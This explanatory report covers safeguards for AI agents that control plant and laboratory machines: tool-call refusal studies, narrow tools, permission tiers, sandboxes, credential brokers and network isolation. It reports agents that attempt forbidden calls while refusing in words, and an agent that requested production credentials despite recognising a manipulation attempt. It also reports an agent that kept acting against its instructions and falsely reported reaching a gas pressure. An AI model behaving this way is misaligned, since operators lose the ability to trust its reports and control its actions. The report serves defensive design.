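People often trust a model because it refuses harmful requests in conversation. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested whether those refusals carry over to tool calls. They gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, mock tools in six fields, including pharmaceuticals and IT infrastructure. In each field, seven scenarios pushed the model toward something forbidden, such as pulling patient records, and two asked for something legitimate. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) was neutral, stressed safety or encouraged tool use. They also varied whether the request named the tool and whether enforcement software was absent, monitoring or blocking. Three runs of each combination produced 17,420 usable results.

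The GAP measure counts runs in which a model attempted a forbidden call but refused in its final message. Under the cautious prompt, 219 such runs remained, about one in twenty. Under the encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in words 266 times but had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of those runs (79%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had done so in 7% of the runs it refused.

Two things complicate these numbers. The scoring used only the last message, so a model that read the patient records and then declined to reveal them counts as a failure, even though its refusal did some good. On a machine, a refusal after the action would come too late. Claude also did well in large part because it avoided tools, calling none in 74% of runs under the neutral prompt. In runs with a tool call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

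Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, avoided the problem of order by testing chat and tool use in separate runs. Of the harmful requests that five open-weight models refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe call when tools were available. However, the wording also differed between the two runs, because the tool version named the tools. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, kept the request the same and changed the context one step at a time. A prompt describing the model as an agent made little difference. Making the tools visible lowered refusals in all eight models, even when they were told to answer in words, and telling them to use the tools lowered refusals further. In total, refusal rates fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points.

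The models still recognized harm, and Rodríguez and colleagues could read this clearly from the models' internal activity, but the signal had to be much stronger before it produced a refusal. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that refusal weakens similarly in models that process images. It attributes part of this to the original request losing prominence as tool results accumulate, as they would for an agent that reads sensor values all night.

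These experiments show that an agent's good record of refusals in chat is no basis for giving it a shell. They don't show that an agent with a shell will damage machinery, because none of them involved machinery and nearly all the pressure came from people asking for something harmful, which a plant's own operators seldom do.

The blocking experiment is more directly useful to a plant. Cartagena and Teixeira found no detectable drop in attempts at forbidden actions when software blocked them, though their samples could have missed a drop smaller than about 10 points. Blocking did reduce leaks of personal data, by 6 to 31 points under the neutral prompt. In one run Claude identified a manipulation attempt and resolved to follow good security practice, but then requested four production credentials anyway, reasoning that the access controls would handle the request. The controls did keep the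 credentials from being released, but on a system without them Claude would have received all four.

### The case for free code

There is, however, a good deal of evidence that agents work better when they can write code. In *Code Mode*, a 2025 post from the network company Cloudflare, Varda and Pai argue that this is because models have learned from code in millions of real projects, but from only a small, artificial set of tool calls. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* adds that ordinary tool calls use more tokens, the fragments in which models process text, because every tool's description and every intermediate result passes through the model. In its example, the ordinary method used 150,000 tokens, while an agent that wrote code and loaded only the descriptions it needed used 2,000.

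*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen et al., 2026) compared writing scripts with issuing tool calls one by one, across 14 models and 309 tasks. Eleven models did at least as well with scripts, and two recent OpenAI models gained 10.6 percentage points. The advantage reached 18.8 points on chains of twelve or more steps. Three older models did much worse with scripts, mostly because they garbled the line breaks, which supports the view that free-form code suits newer models best.

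The web-hosting company Vercel has an internal agent that answers staff questions about company data. Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent’s tools* describes how engineers replaced nearly all of the agent's 17 specialized tools with one that runs any shell command. On five test queries, the number of successes rose from four to five and the average time fell from 275 seconds to 77. The test is tiny, but the engineers' explanation is persuasive. They concluded that they had been spending their time on tools to do reasoning that the model could now do itself.

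Another argument for broad access is that plants already accept it for people. A maintenance engineer with a laptop can often write any value to any PLC on the line, and it seems odd to trust an agent less if it makes fewer mistakes. Broad access can also help with faults nobody foresaw. A fixed list of operations covers only what its designers imagined, so when a line stops at three in the morning because two devices' timestamps don't match, the command that fixes it may well be missing. Each hour of waiting for an expert then costs the plant money.

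Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) found in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* that pass rates differed by less than three points between coding agents with a full set of tools, with a shell and basic reading tools, and with a single code-running tool. The choice of tools affected cost more than pass rates. However, all three versions could run shell commands, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents that can't.

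In the chains that Patel and colleagues tested, an agent making single calls waited for each result before making the next call, while an agent writing a script worked out the intermediate values from its own knowledge and put them in the script. That is fine when the value is the area of a square. If it is the temperature of a furnace, the script has to read it from the sensor, and it is dangerous for the model to fill in a plausible number instead.

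In a comparison between an agent and an engineer with a laptop, the number of changes each makes matters as much as their skill. An engineer who makes 20 changes a day and gets one in 1,000 harmfully wrong makes a harmful change about every 50 days. An agent that is ten times as reliable but makes 2,000 changes a day makes one about every five days. An engineer standing at the machine can also hear that something is wrong.

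Models also improve unevenly. Anthropic reported in September that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent predecessors. And agents can sometimes handle an unforeseen fault with commands already on the list. In Köhle and colleagues' simulated factory, the agents got around the dead conveyor using only a fixed set of operations. Still, some faults will need a command that isn't on the list, and that part of the objection stands.

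### Computing is one power, actuating another

Most arguments for letting an agent run arbitrary code are about computing tasks, such as searching files, comparing logs, fitting curves and trying out plans. Moving a motor is a separate power, so an agent can run code for these tasks without having unrestricted control of the motors.

Advocates of shell and code access restrict it in their own systems. In Varda and Pai's design, the agent's code runs in a sandbox without internet access. It can reach only the services the developer has connected, and the passwords for those services stay outside the sandbox, where the code can't read them. Vercel's agent, the best-known success of "just give it a shell", can run any command, but its shell runs in a sandbox that contains copies of documentation files. It queries the database through a separate tool, and a Vercel talk describes that access as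 read-only, so the agent can't change the data it was built to query. Anthropic says that running an agent's code requires sandboxing, resource limits and monitoring.

A plant could copy this by giving the agent a shell in a sandbox with yesterday's sensor logs, the manuals and a simulator. The agent could write a thousand lines of code there to find out why the coating is too thin. Once it had an answer, it would call `set_speed(95)`, and the governor would check that command like any other. The agent would keep all the benefits that the experiments measured, and the only drawback would be the time the check takes.

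Three conditions have to hold for this to work. First, the tools at the boundary must be narrow. Cloudflare's *Code Mode* describes agent code that runs with no file system and no general internet access but can still send requests to the company's API. That suits Cloudflare's purpose, but on a plant, even a perfect sandbox would leave the agent with arbitrary machine access if it were connected to a tool that writes any value to any address. Second, the governor must account for volume, since a loop can send a permitted command ten thousand times before anyone notices. Third, installing a control program must be treated as actuation and needs its own check, because code that the agent writes for the PLC acts on the machine from below the governor once somebody installs it.

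### What "never" should cover

The defensible rule is narrower than a ban on all arbitrary access, because it separates computing from actuating. A generative model's output should reach a production machine's actuators, or the software that limits them, only through a fixed set of operations that something independent of the model checks. This rule forbids giving the model a general write tool on a live line, a shell on the engineering workstation or the right to install unreviewed PLC programs, but it allows a shell in a sandbox.

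Diagnosis justifies the clearest exception. An agent looking for an unknown fault may need to read any variable in the plant, and reading a value rarely moves anything, so broad read access is reasonable even where broad write access isn't. Diagnosis sometimes requires writing directly to a device, and Du and colleagues deliberately keep such access as an "escape hatch" at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility. Plant operators who want an escape hatch should first isolate the machine's hazardous energy, then have a person open the access for that job and set it to expire. This also answers the three-in-the-morning objection, although somebody would have to be woken up to open the access.

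Commissioning, the work of getting a new machine running, is a harder case. Nobody has written the narrow tools yet, so the agent needs general commands. But guards may be off and interlocks untested, so this is also when they are least reliable. Allowing general commands is defensible if engineers first install and test the interlocks themselves and then let the agent work with nobody inside the fence.

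The rule is also unnecessary for a machine that would do no harm even if every output were set to its worst value at the worst moment. If a small laboratory heater can't get hot enough to burn anyone or start a fire, and nobody minds losing the sample, an agent may write any value to it. Shell access to the computer attached to the heater has to be judged separately, because if that computer shares a network with the rest of the plant, the shell may reach machines that can do serious harm.

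## Narrow tools and tiered permissions

A fixed set of operations can still be too broad if it includes a general write tool, as the set built by Hofmann and colleagues does. Someone therefore has to decide what each operation does, which arguments it accepts, who may call it, and when the machine should reject the call.

The most detailed advice on this comes from the Advanced Photon Source, where agents already run measurements. Du and colleagues published its design principles in September 2026, and the most relevant one is "Do not rely on the agent to enforce physical safety boundaries." Limits on travel, speed and exposure belong in the firmware or the control library. If they aren't there, the tool's own code has to enforce them.

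### Whole tasks instead of device writes

Taking an image at an X-ray beamline means moving motors, opening a shutter, reading a detector and closing the shutter again. An agent with a separate tool for each device can get any of these steps wrong or do them in the wrong order. Du and colleagues recommend a single `acquire_image` tool, for which the model supplies only the locations and scan step sizes, while ordinary code runs the sequence.

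At the facility's hard X-ray nanoprobe, for example, a user asked for a fine scan around the center of an interface visible in earlier images. The agent fitted a line to the interface, calculated its center and called `acquire_fine_scan` once with those coordinates. Picking the wrong spot would have produced a useless scan, whereas a similar mistake with a raw motor tool might have driven a stage into the optics.

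The facility provides device-level access for tasks its high-level tools don't cover, but agents can reach it easily. BAIT MCP, a tool server for the facility's beamlines, offers this access through `set_device`, alongside `run_plan`, which runs a prepared measurement procedure. Both act on the hardware as soon as the agent calls them, with no approval step in the server. Its designers leave approval to the software that runs the agent, and Du and colleagues warn that software without an approval step will move hardware unreviewed. A plant that wants device writes to remain the exception would do better to require a separate key for them.

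### Arguments with units and ranges

*Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (dos Reis and Dravid, 2026) defines 30 tools for controlling an electron microscope. Each tool argument has a type and, where applicable, a unit and a range. For example, the stage may tilt between −80° and +80°, and an exposure may last from 0.001 to 60 seconds. The server checks every call before contacting the instrument and refuses any field it doesn't recognize. These checks are needed because models send well-formed calls with invalid values, such as a tilt of 95° or a negative exposure.

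A refused call returns an error that names the field and the limit. The Model Context Protocol specification provides for such errors so that the model can correct itself. This is convenient but slightly risky, because a model given a maximum of 80° may then request 80°, which is valid but may still be wrong. It makes sense to log refusals and have someone review them, since an agent that keeps hitting a limit has probably misunderstood its task.

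A value in the wrong unit can also fall within the range. Suppose the operator wants an exposure of 20 milliseconds and the model sends 20. The server treats this as 20 seconds, which is within the range, and exposes the sample for a thousand times too long. Putting the unit in the argument's name, as in `exposure_s`, makes this mistake less likely. With a tighter range for each kind of sample, the server would reject the value.

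dos Reis and Dravid call their method "bounded execution" and expressly not safety, because it replaces neither interlocks nor a model of beam damage. They tested it only on a simulator. All 120 tests of the software itself passed, while tests with small language models in the loop passed 12 to 15 times out of 15, depending on the run.

### Reading without writing

Most of what an agent does for a plant is reading, so the most useful single division is between tools that read and tools that write. Du and colleagues favor enforcing it with a gateway on the network between the agent's computer and EPICS, the control software that many accelerators use. The gateway exposes a named list of variables as read-only and opens for writing only the few that a particular job needs. A script that opens its own connection could bypass a check inside the tool, but it would still have to go through the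 gateway.

The control system of the facility's accelerator has a few million channels and no natural boundaries between instruments, so a bad write can affect every beamline at once. Agents there mostly read. When they are allowed to write, the software checks each request against a list of permitted channels and a limit for each channel. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes the underlying platform, which also requires a person to approve operations that write to the control system.

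Osprey also uses a language model to judge which tools are relevant to each request, and the planner sees only those. This filter, which could easily be mistaken for a permission, is meant to keep the prompt short. Hiding a tool doesn't withdraw the right to use it, because the tool may appear if someone words a later request differently.

MCP servers can label their tools as "read-only", "destructive" or "safe to repeat", but Model Context Protocol (2026) explained in a March blog post that these labels are hints. An unlabeled tool is assumed to write data and is treated as one that may be destructive. This is a sensible default, but a server can still label a tool read-only when it deletes files. The labels help determine when to show a user an approval screen.

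### Levels, tiers and keys

Writing covers everything from a small change of speed to a new control program, so plants need finer divisions. Kersting and Benndorf arranged the access of their disc-sorting assistant in four levels, each with greater consequences than the one before:

| Level | What the assistant does | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advisory | Answers in text and calls no tools | A question |
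| 2. Code generation | Shows a PLC program in the chat | A request for code |
| 3. Compilation | Has the program compiled and returns any errors | The engineer starts it |
| 4. Deployment | Transfers the program to the PLC | The engineer confirms it |

In the demonstration, an engineer asked for a sequence of five discs, compiled the program, asked whether a black disc could also take an insert, compiled again and deployed. The levels separate conversation from action well, but they don't restrict the action itself, because one confirmation at level 4 covers any program. The evidence so far is thin, since it comes from one small plant and includes no quantitative evaluation. In practice, the model couldn't work from the list of signals and labels alone, and somebody had to explain where the magazines were and which way the belt ran.

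When no engineer is there to approve an action, the agent's permissions have to be tied to its key. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lets a server vary its list of tools with the caller's authorization, so an agent with a read-only key doesn't have to be shown the write tools. The server still has to check the key at every call, because a program can call a tool that was not on the list it received.

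A simpler option is to let the agent act under the user's login. Lightfall (Pandolfi, Guenzing et al., 2026), a control platform now in testing at a beamline of the Advanced Light Source in Berkeley, does this. It generates the agent's main tools from the same interface that draws the operator's screens, and the user's login governs both. When somebody adds a panel, the agent can use it at once. That suits a beamline, where the equipment changes with every experiment, but it recreates Hardy's confused deputy problem, because the agent acts with the user's authority and nobody has decided, operation by operation, what it should be able to do. Giving the agent a separate key avoids this, but someone has to maintain the list of operations the key allows.

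### One controller at a time

A permitted command can still come too often, or while something else is using the machine. The MCP specification requires a rate limit but doesn't set the number. Rate limits stop runaway loops but do little about ordinary mistakes. A limit of one speed change every ten seconds, for example, would still permit 8,640 changes a day. If one in 10,000 were harmful, an agent working at that limit would make almost one harmful change a day on average.

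Two legitimate callers can also send conflicting commands, for example when an agent starts a scan while an operator is moving the same stage. Du and colleagues want every route to the hardware to share a single lock, so that only its holder can move anything. The lock should record who holds it and for which equipment, expire safely if the holder crashes, and let an operator override it. It has to sit where commands from agents, screens and scripts all pass, because a lock in the agent's own software only prevents conflicts between that agent's own commands.

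MCP has no standard way to reserve an instrument. *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol with reservations and a signed description of each instrument's physical limits, but nobody has implemented it yet. An ordinary tool schema can already express simple limits, as in the electron microscope tools, but it can't express a reservation, because a reservation governs what other callers may do.

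BAIT MCP refuses writes while an instrument is busy by passing requests to a queue server that runs one measurement procedure at a time. Reads run in the background, but a write needs the same single slot as a procedure, so the queue server refuses any write that arrives during a scan. The protection covers only requests that pass through the queue server, which can't detect an operator jogging a motor by hand or a second program writing directly to EPICS. The accelerator has no such queue, and its platform doesn't yet arbitrate between agents that request the same equipment. According to Du and colleagues, this hasn't mattered in practice because so few writes are allowed.

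### A sputtering machine with three tiers

The fullest account of tiered permissions on a machine that makes something is *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026), from a university laboratory in Haining, China. An agent wrote and ran the recipes for mirrors made of alternating ruthenium and carbon layers. The combined thickness of one pair of layers, called the period, determines which X-rays the mirror reflects at which angle. The target was 30 pairs with a period of 6.85 nanometers, and in such mirrors the period must be accurate to about 0.1 nanometers.

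The machine is a magnetron sputtering system, in which a plasma knocks atoms off a block of material and they settle on a piece of glass. A shutter controls how long each layer grows, so the layer's thickness is roughly the deposition rate multiplied by that time. At the laboratory's recorded rate of 0.0403 nanometers per second, a 5.38-nanometer carbon layer takes about 133 seconds.

A PLC runs the vacuum system, and the workstation can read the vacuum's state but cannot command it. The agent worked through the workstation, so no key could have let it switch off the pumps. This is probably the strongest limit on the agent, because it doesn't depend on a check that might fail. The gas supply is less protected, because both the PLC and the workstation can control it, and the agent's recipes opened and closed gas valves.

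An MCP server, which the study calls the bridge, offers 17 tools in three tiers. Each tier includes the ones above it in this table:

| Tier | Tools added | What they allow |
|---|---|---|
| Read | 12 | Inspect devices, readings, alarms, interlock rules, logs and past runs |
| Recipe | 4 | Validate, upload, start and abort a recipe |
| Manual | 1 | Command a device directly |

The bridge only forwards calls. Five mechanisms in the control software decide what happens to them:

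- Without a particular license feature, the agent server doesn't start.
- Each key carries a tier.
- Two settings for the whole installation can lower every key, so that a Manual key works only as a Recipe key, or a Recipe key only as a Read key.
- The software checks each incoming command against the key's tier again.
- The interlocks act on the same path that serves the operator's panels, so an interlock that stops an operator also stops the agent. The software also accepts no manual command while a recipe is running.

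The installation-wide settings guard against a mistake like the one with the PocketOS token, since even a carelessly created key can't exceed what the installation allows.

The agent held a Recipe key, which gives access to four tools. One of them accepts a whole program in the machine's recipe language, and such a program can set power supplies, move the stage and adjust gas flows. An engineer who issues a Recipe key is therefore giving the agent control of the power supplies, even though it can't command them directly. The agent diagnosed problems by running short test recipes, which its key permitted. The Recipe and Manual tiers thus differ less in what the agent can control than in how it does so. The control software validates a recipe before saving it and keeps it with the log of the run.

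Penkov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has deliberately tried to break these permissions. Wang and colleagues did attack the safeguards on their own trapped-ion system, which issues tokens that each authorize a single operation.

### Three recipes, four mirrors

Before any deposition, Penkov and colleagues decided that a mirror would pass if its average period was within 3% of the reference. Three earlier runs with identical timing had differed by 1.7%, so the threshold was reasonable for this machine. The first chamber run deposited nothing, because no plasma formed. Four scored mirrors followed:

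| Run | Recipe | Average period | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | From the recorded rates | 8.254 nm | 20.5% | Fail |
| 3 | The same recipe again | 8.191 nm | 19.6% | Fail |
| 4 | First correction | 6.695 nm | 2.26% | Pass |
| 5 | Second correction | 6.796 nm | 0.79% | Pass |

The initial error came from the laboratory's records, because carbon was growing about 30% faster than the recorded rate. The agent used measurements of the two failed mirrors to fit a new model, thickness = *r*(*t* − *t*₀), where *r* is the growth rate, *t* is the time and *t*₀ is a delay of 6.07 seconds before a layer effectively starts to grow. At the new carbon rate of 0.05516 nanometers per second, a 5.38-nanometer layer needed 5.38 ÷ 0.05516 + 6.07, or about 103.6 seconds, and the next mirror passed.

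This is a good result for an agent that started from a faulty record, but it covers only three distinct recipes, one pair of materials and one chamber. The planned comparison with a newly written human recipe never took place, so the scores measure only distance from the target period. The agent also had help from a separate supervising model session, which extracted the rates from the archive, and from people, who amended the instructions seven times, partly to add knowledge about the machine that the records lacked.

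The experiment restricted the agent's access to data as tightly as its access to the machine. In the laboratory's electronic notebook, the agent could read and write only its own project, and it had no file, shell or web tools. It therefore couldn't look up the reference recipe or alter the measurements used to score it.

The paper declares that its lead author, Oleksiy Penkov, owns the company that sells the control software, the notebook and the MCP servers for both. It also declares that another author holds a minority share in that company and that a third is a director of the firm that built the machine. These interests are less of a concern for the mirror results, because the whole team knew the threshold beforehand and X-ray measurements determined the score. They matter more for the permissions, which no outsider has tested.

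### Sixteen defects

Penkov and colleagues list all 16 defects that the chamber runs exposed, although many are in the lead author's own products. Seven were in the control software, its recipe validator, its configuration or one of the laboratory's own recipes. Two were in the bridge. The other seven were mostly in the notebook and the software that ran the agent, and Penkov and colleagues attribute one of these seven to an operator.

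The validator treated some punctuation in comments as commands. It also didn't check parameter names, so a wrong name caused a failure only once the recipe was running. In five consecutive runs, the first pressure setting didn't take effect and the recipe paused, but the agent's retry worked each time. A production engineer would probably be most troubled that such a pause didn't close any valves or stop the gas, because nobody had defined a state for the machine to hold while it waited. This is wasteful with a harmless gas and could be dangerous with a flammable one.

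The paper attributes none of the 16 faults to the agent, partly because the list leaves out decisions. A separate passage describes two lapses by the agent. When the machine refused three uploads because it was in local mode, the agent kept checking for a change of mode, although its instructions told it to stop. It also reported reaching a gas pressure that it hadn't reached. Neither lapse affected a recipe, and the machine's block on uploads held even though the agent didn't follow its instructions.

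### Four hazards of a machine interface

From these runs Penkov and colleagues draw four hazards that they expect in any interface between an agent and hardware.

The control software reports success when it accepts a command, before the device has acted. If an interlock then blocks the action, the refusal appears only in the event log. Every command therefore needs a second call that reads the device's state. Building that check into the tool is safer than relying on the model to make the call. The check also needs a sensor that measures the command's effect. In the first chamber run, the power supplies were delivering 0 volts while the software still showed an old reading, and the agent couldn't tell that there was no plasma. Penkov could see this by looking at the machine and ordered the abort.

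If the connection drops after the agent sends a command, the agent can't tell whether the machine carried it out, and sending it again could toggle a valve twice. The bridge therefore repeats only reads after a reconnection, and the agent has to check the machine's state before doing anything else. Good tool design removes some of the danger, for example by providing `set_valve(open)`, which is harmless to repeat, instead of `toggle_valve()`. For longer jobs, Du and colleagues recommend giving each operation a lasting identifier, so that the agent's software can check what happened to it before submitting it again. They add that even this can't guarantee that a physical action happens exactly once.

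A caller can't assume that a command has taken effect just because the call returned. The direct device command takes its arguments in different forms for different devices. In one case the software accepted the wrong form and discarded the command without logging anything, so the caller treated a power supply as on when it was off. A server should refuse whatever doesn't match its schema and record the refusal. Aborting a recipe starts a shutdown of about 30 seconds, but the abort call returns almost at once, and a dialog box left open by the recipe can stall the shutdown until someone closes it. The tool should report that the machine is stopping until the hardware confirms that it has stopped, and recipes that run unattended shouldn't open dialog boxes. Dangers that can't wait 30 seconds need a safeguard other than the abort tool.

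Readings can be out of date without any sign of it. The machine's list of active alarms keeps every alarm until an operator resets it, so an entry shows only that something went wrong at some point since the last reset. Every reading should carry a source and a time, as Du and colleagues advise, and the system should refuse to act on one that is too old. Errors should also state their cause. A missing key, a missing license and a disabled server all look to the agent like a server that doesn't answer. BAIT MCP, by contrast, distinguishes an unreachable queue server from an unknown device. A deliberately vague answer is sometimes appropriate, as when the study's notebook gives the same refusal for a forbidden record as for one that doesn't exist, but there is no reason to hide a sensor failure from the agent.

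### What the permissions let through

On the first attempt at the second chamber run, the operator forgot to load the glass. The machine deposited all its layers onto an empty holder and finished normally, with no alarm. Every command was permitted and every interlock was satisfied. Neither the agent nor the control software could have detected the missing glass, because the machine has no sensor for it. A thickness check later that day revealed the mistake.

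The recipe for the first two mirrors had also passed the validator with no findings. It was correct in form and within every limit, but it produced a period 20% too long because the permissions contain no model of how a film grows. The same weakness affected the ruthenium layer that bonds the mirror to the glass. The agent used a rate measured on layers about 1.5 nanometers thick, so a layer meant to be 19.7 nanometers thick came out at about 13. Only X-ray measurements of the finished mirrors exposed these errors.

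The operator applies the laboratory's written limits on film thickness, run time and how fast the power may rise. A software validator could enforce at least the run-time limit, but it couldn't detect that a recorded rate was out of date, because that takes a measurement.

Penkov caught the most worrying error while preparing new instructions, before it reached the chamber. The machine's configuration file had the argon and nitrogen valve labels swapped, so any recipe that specified argon would have used nitrogen. Every earlier recipe for the emulator, the software imitation of the machine, had matched the file but was wrong for the real machine. The emulator couldn't reveal the problem because it read the same file. Typed arguments, permission tiers and locks would all have let the command through. To find such an error, someone has to open each valve in turn and check which gas comes out.

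## Sandboxes for the agent's code, credentials and network

Narrow tools and tiered keys restrict an agent only if it has no other way to reach the machine. An agent that runs code could open its own connection to the PLC, read a password from a file or edit the settings of the software that limits it. A sandbox has to block all of these actions while still letting the agent run code.

### Enclosing the code

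To read a disk or open a network connection, a program must send a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel can deny the request.

The lightest sandboxes enclose a single command. On Linux, Claude Code runs shell commands through a program called bubblewrap, which restricts which files the command and anything it starts can access. The commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds, but by default they can read nearly the whole computer, including files that contain passwords. That is convenient on a programmer's laptop, but on a computer with saved PLC logins, an engineer should block reading except in listed folders.

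Some files inside the project folder also need protection because the agent's software loads its settings from them. A command that edited those files could grant itself new permissions, or add a program that runs outside the sandbox at the next start. Claude Code therefore blocks writes to them. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also keeps its settings folder read-only, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

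An administrator can also forbid particular system calls. Docker, a widely used program for running containers, blocks about 44 of them by default, and Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* notes that a custom filter can block more. Codex combines such a filter with bubblewrap on Linux. Claude Code has an optional filter that blocks Unix sockets, the connections through which programs on one computer exchange data. A command can use a socket to reach a program with far more power than it has. Access to Docker's socket, for example, effectively gives a command control of the host computer.

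A container gives a group of programs their own view of files, processes and network. Anthropic's example of a hardened container makes the system files read-only, disconnects the network, and limits the agent to 2 gigabytes of memory and 100 processes. But containers share the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let code escape the container. A program called gVisor reduces this risk by handling most system calls itself, before they reach the host's kernel. A virtual machine isolates code more strongly by running a complete operating system, with its own kernel, on simulated hardware.

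| Enclosure | What it stops | What it shares with the host | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox around commands | Access to files and networks outside a list | The kernel | Very little speed, little setup |
| Container | The same, plus access to other programs and excessive use of memory | The kernel | Little speed, moderate setup |
| Container with gVisor | Most direct contact with the kernel as well | A small part of the kernel | Almost nothing for calculation, but simple system calls take about twice as long and heavy opening and closing of files up to 10 to 200 times as long |
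| Virtual machine | Direct contact with the host's kernel | The software that simulates the hardware | The most overhead in general and the most setup |

A virtual machine can add little overhead. Firecracker, a stripped-down type, starts in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 mebibytes of memory. That delay is negligible for an agent that waits a second or more for each reply from its model. gVisor would work equally well for curve fitting, but it could be very slow for a script that opens 100,000 small log files. A virtual machine is therefore usually the better choice for an agent that analyzes plant data, provided somebody has time to set it up and maintain it.

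A sandbox restricts only the programs that run inside it. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, while its file-editing tools, local MCP servers and some helper programs run outside. If the agent's editing tool can change the program files of a machine's MCP server, a sandbox around the shell won't protect them. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* therefore calls the shell sandbox insufficient for fully unattended work and recommends putting the entire agent inside a container, a virtual machine or a standalone version of the sandbox. Much of the PLC programming software used in factories runs on Windows, where Claude Code's sandbox works only inside a Linux layer, while Codex's sandbox has a Windows version.

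Sandboxes also save people work. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. The figure comes from the vendor and measures interruptions to programmers rather than harm avoided. Fewer prompts should still help, because people who click "approve" all day stop reading what they approve. If calculations in a sandbox need no approval, operators can concentrate on the few requests that would change something on the production line.

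### Closing the network by default

File limits and network limits depend on each other, because an agent with unrestricted network access could send out any secret it can read, and one with unrestricted file access could alter the system to regain network access.

Denying outbound connections by default works well because an agent needs few of them. On Linux, Claude Code runs a sandboxed command in a separate network space whose only way out is a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards traffic. The proxy checks the name of each requested site against a list of allowed sites that starts out empty, and by default a person decides about any site not on it. Codex starts with network access off.

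OpenAI's cloud version of Codex also installs the software a task needs while the environment is online, then runs the agent offline unless the user has enabled internet access. A plant could do the same by installing the analysis libraries and then disconnecting the sandbox before the agent starts.

An agent can still leak data through a permitted site, because it can send that site anything it can read. Claude Code's proxy checks only the site's name by default and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so code in the sandbox may be able to reach other sites through a permitted one. Permitting a site as broad as github.com also gives an attacker many places to collect stolen files. An agent that monitors a production line needs perhaps two destinations, so its list of permitted sites can be short.

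In a factory, the most dangerous network addresses are local, whereas the designers of coding agents worry mostly about the internet. PLCs normally have private addresses, such as those starting with 10. Codex's proxy blocks private addresses by default, even if a permitted name resolves to one, but someone who turns on the network without turning on the proxy gives the agent unrestricted outbound access. Claude Code's proxy blocks names that resolve to the computer itself, but it connects to a private address if the name is on the permitted list. If an engineer permits every name ending in `.plant.example` so that the agent can read manuals, that proxy will also let the agent reach any PLCs whose names have that ending. It is safer to run the sandbox on a computer that has no route to the PLCs, because a careless entry in the list can't create one.

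### Keys that stay outside

Any code in a sandbox can read a password stored there. Without escaping the sandbox, the code can use the password on every service it can reach, or copy it to a permitted site where somebody else picks it up. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* points out that keeping the password in a secure store doesn't help if software then loads it into the sandbox.

Secrets also turn up in folders that nobody thinks of as sensitive, as happened at PocketOS. Anthropic lists files to remove before giving an agent even read-only access, including settings files, private keys and saved cloud logins. A plant engineer would need to add saved PLC connections and old backup scripts, which often contain a password in plain text.

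The remedy is a credential broker, a program outside the sandbox that holds the key and makes the authorized call on the agent's behalf:

1. The agent's code sends a request without the key, or with a meaningless placeholder where the key would go.
2. The broker checks whether it may send this request to this destination.
3. It adds the real key and forwards the request.
4. It passes back the answer, which should not contain the key.

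Claude Code's web version handles the version-control program git this way. Inside the sandbox, git logs in to the broker with a limited-scope credential. The broker checks, for example, that the agent is sending changes only to the permitted branch of the code, then attaches the real token.

Claude Code on a user's own computer has a simpler option called masking. Commands get a placeholder instead of the real key, and the proxy substitutes the key on requests to chosen sites. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to do this. If it can't, masking fails safely, because the site receives only the placeholder and the login fails without exposing the key. The default is less safe when a search pattern marks which part of a file is secret. If the pattern matches nothing, commands can read the real file.

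Many deployments seem to run without brokers. VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials* reported in May 2026 that agents in most production deployments hold their own tokens, so an attacker who compromises an agent also gets its tokens.

A broker hides the key from the agent but uses it on the agent's behalf. An agent misled by a supplier's PDF can still request any operation the broker allows, which recreates Hardy's confused deputy problem. The git broker limits this by checking the operation, but masking doesn't, because the proxy inserts the key into any request to a chosen site, whatever the request does. A broker for machine commands should work like the git broker and accept only a few named operations.

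Many older machines can't be protected by hiding a key from the agent, because they don't require one. Modbus, a common industrial protocol from the 1970s, has no passwords in its basic form, and a device that uses it will usually obey any computer that can connect. The plant therefore has to control which computers have a network route to the device.

### Where the agent belongs in a plant

CISA advises plants to push data out of the control network for AI systems to use, without giving those systems lasting access to the network. Any new connection should go through the plant's existing demilitarized zone (DMZ), a small network between the office and the machines where each side can leave data for the other without connecting directly. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports a finding by the consulting firm Booz Allen that agents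 can cross unfamiliar industrial networks within minutes, a strong reason to keep these networks separate.

In January 2026, several governments published eight principles for OT connections that give similar advice. Rockwell Automation's *Secure connectivity principles for operational technology* summarizes one of them as making all traffic outbound-only and opening access only when someone needs it. NCSC-NZ's *Secure connectivity principles for operational technology (OT)* (2026) describes the principles as goals rather than minimum requirements, so a plant with old equipment can work towards them in stages.

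A data diode is the strictest way to send data out of the control network. OT Security Notes' *Data Diodes* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a device on the control network sends light through an optical fiber to a receiver outside it. The receiving side has no transmitter and no return fiber, so nothing can travel back. A firewall can also block inbound traffic, but someone can reprogram it to let traffic in. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance notes that nobody can reprogram a diode this way, because its hardware sets the direction.

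A diode carries data only one way, so the sender gets no confirmation that its data arrived. If the records are numbered, the receiver can detect a gap but can't request the missing ones. This hardly matters for a stream of temperatures and weights, since a new reading soon replaces the lost one.

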